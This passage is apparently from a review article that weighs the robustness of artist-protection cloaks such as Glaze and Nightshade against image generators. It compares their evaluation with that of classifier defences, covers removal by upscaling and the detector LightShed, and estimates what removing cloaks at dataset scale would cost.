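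Tang and Bharati's comparison of protected and unprotected pictures after the same edits is a better guide. The protected pictures always ended up less similar to the originals, even after four edits, so the protections still had some effect. The main experiments used InstructPix2Pix, an editor derived from Stable Diffusion, and did not test deliberate removal of the protections. The result is encouraging for pictures that casual users edit with such a model, but it does not contradict the studies of other models or of removal.

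### Comparison with tests of classifier defences

Computing a cloak is mathematically an attack, often PGD within an L∞ limit. But claims about cloaks need the same kind of testing as claims about defences, because a failed attempt to remove a cloak may only mean that the removal method was too weak. Designers of cloaks, like those of early defences, have often tested their own tools against weak opponents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses of adversarial examples, find that most evaluations still use adversaries that adapt weakly or not at all.

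Some methods of measuring robustness in classifiers also apply here. Park and colleagues varied the distortion limit and obtained something like a robustness curve. With their new objective and PGD, the face score fell from 0.405 at 2/255 to 0.134 at 8/255 and 0.035 at 16/255. Pleimling and colleagues propose using general image models as a baseline in every future test, which would give the field a fixed minimum test, much as AutoAttack did for classifiers.

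Zhang and colleagues note that the hardest test for a cloak is a model its designer has never seen, because owners rarely know which system will process their pictures. This differs from classifier defences, for which the hardest test is an attacker with full access to the model. Many classifier defences also withstood standard attacks until someone designed an adaptive one, whereas noisy upscaling removed PDM's protection without being adapted to PDM.

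Cloaks are also harder to score than attacks on classifiers, because an imitation can partly succeed, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Shan and colleagues see this as an advantage for Glaze, because even a weakened cloak still shifts the generated style a little, while a weakened attack on a classifier may leave the label unchanged. Partial success also makes results depend on who judges the pictures and what they compare them with. No counterpart to RobustBench tests Glaze, Nightshade, PhotoGuard and Anti-DreamBooth under one set of rules, and the studies above used different generators, tasks and scores.

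### Is a higher cost worth having without a guarantee?

Shan and colleagues told Glaze's users from the start that future methods might defeat it, and Nightshade's developers said that it was unlikely to stay effective over long periods. Co-developer Ben Zhao said in a University of Chicago podcast that Nightshade gives copyright "a little bit of teeth". Its developers say it is meant to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that paying artists for a licence becomes a realistic alternative.

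The computing time needed to remove cloaks depends on who is copying. If removal takes one second per picture on one graphics processor, someone who wants to imitate an artist from 20 pictures needs 20 seconds. Cleaning LAION, a public collection of about 5 billion web pictures, would take about 158 years of processor time, compared with about 23 years for training Stable Diffusion 2.1. The argument that cloaks take too long to remove is therefore much stronger for Nightshade, which targets large-scale training, than for Glaze, which has to stop a single determined imitator. A fast detector like LightShed weakens this argument even for Nightshade, because a company could clean or discard only the flagged pictures.

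The Glaze Project compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful but imperfect, and expects artists to apply new versions as attacks improve. But a new version can't protect copies that someone has already saved. Hönig and colleagues raise this objection for art, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised it earlier for faces.

Foerster and colleagues, who broke both tools, still want better ones and say they published LightShed partly to warn artists of the risk. As with face cloaks, the warning matters most to people who would otherwise keep their pictures offline. In the Glaze survey, more than 95% of artists posted their work online, and 53% of those who did expected to remove some of it or post less because of AI imitation.
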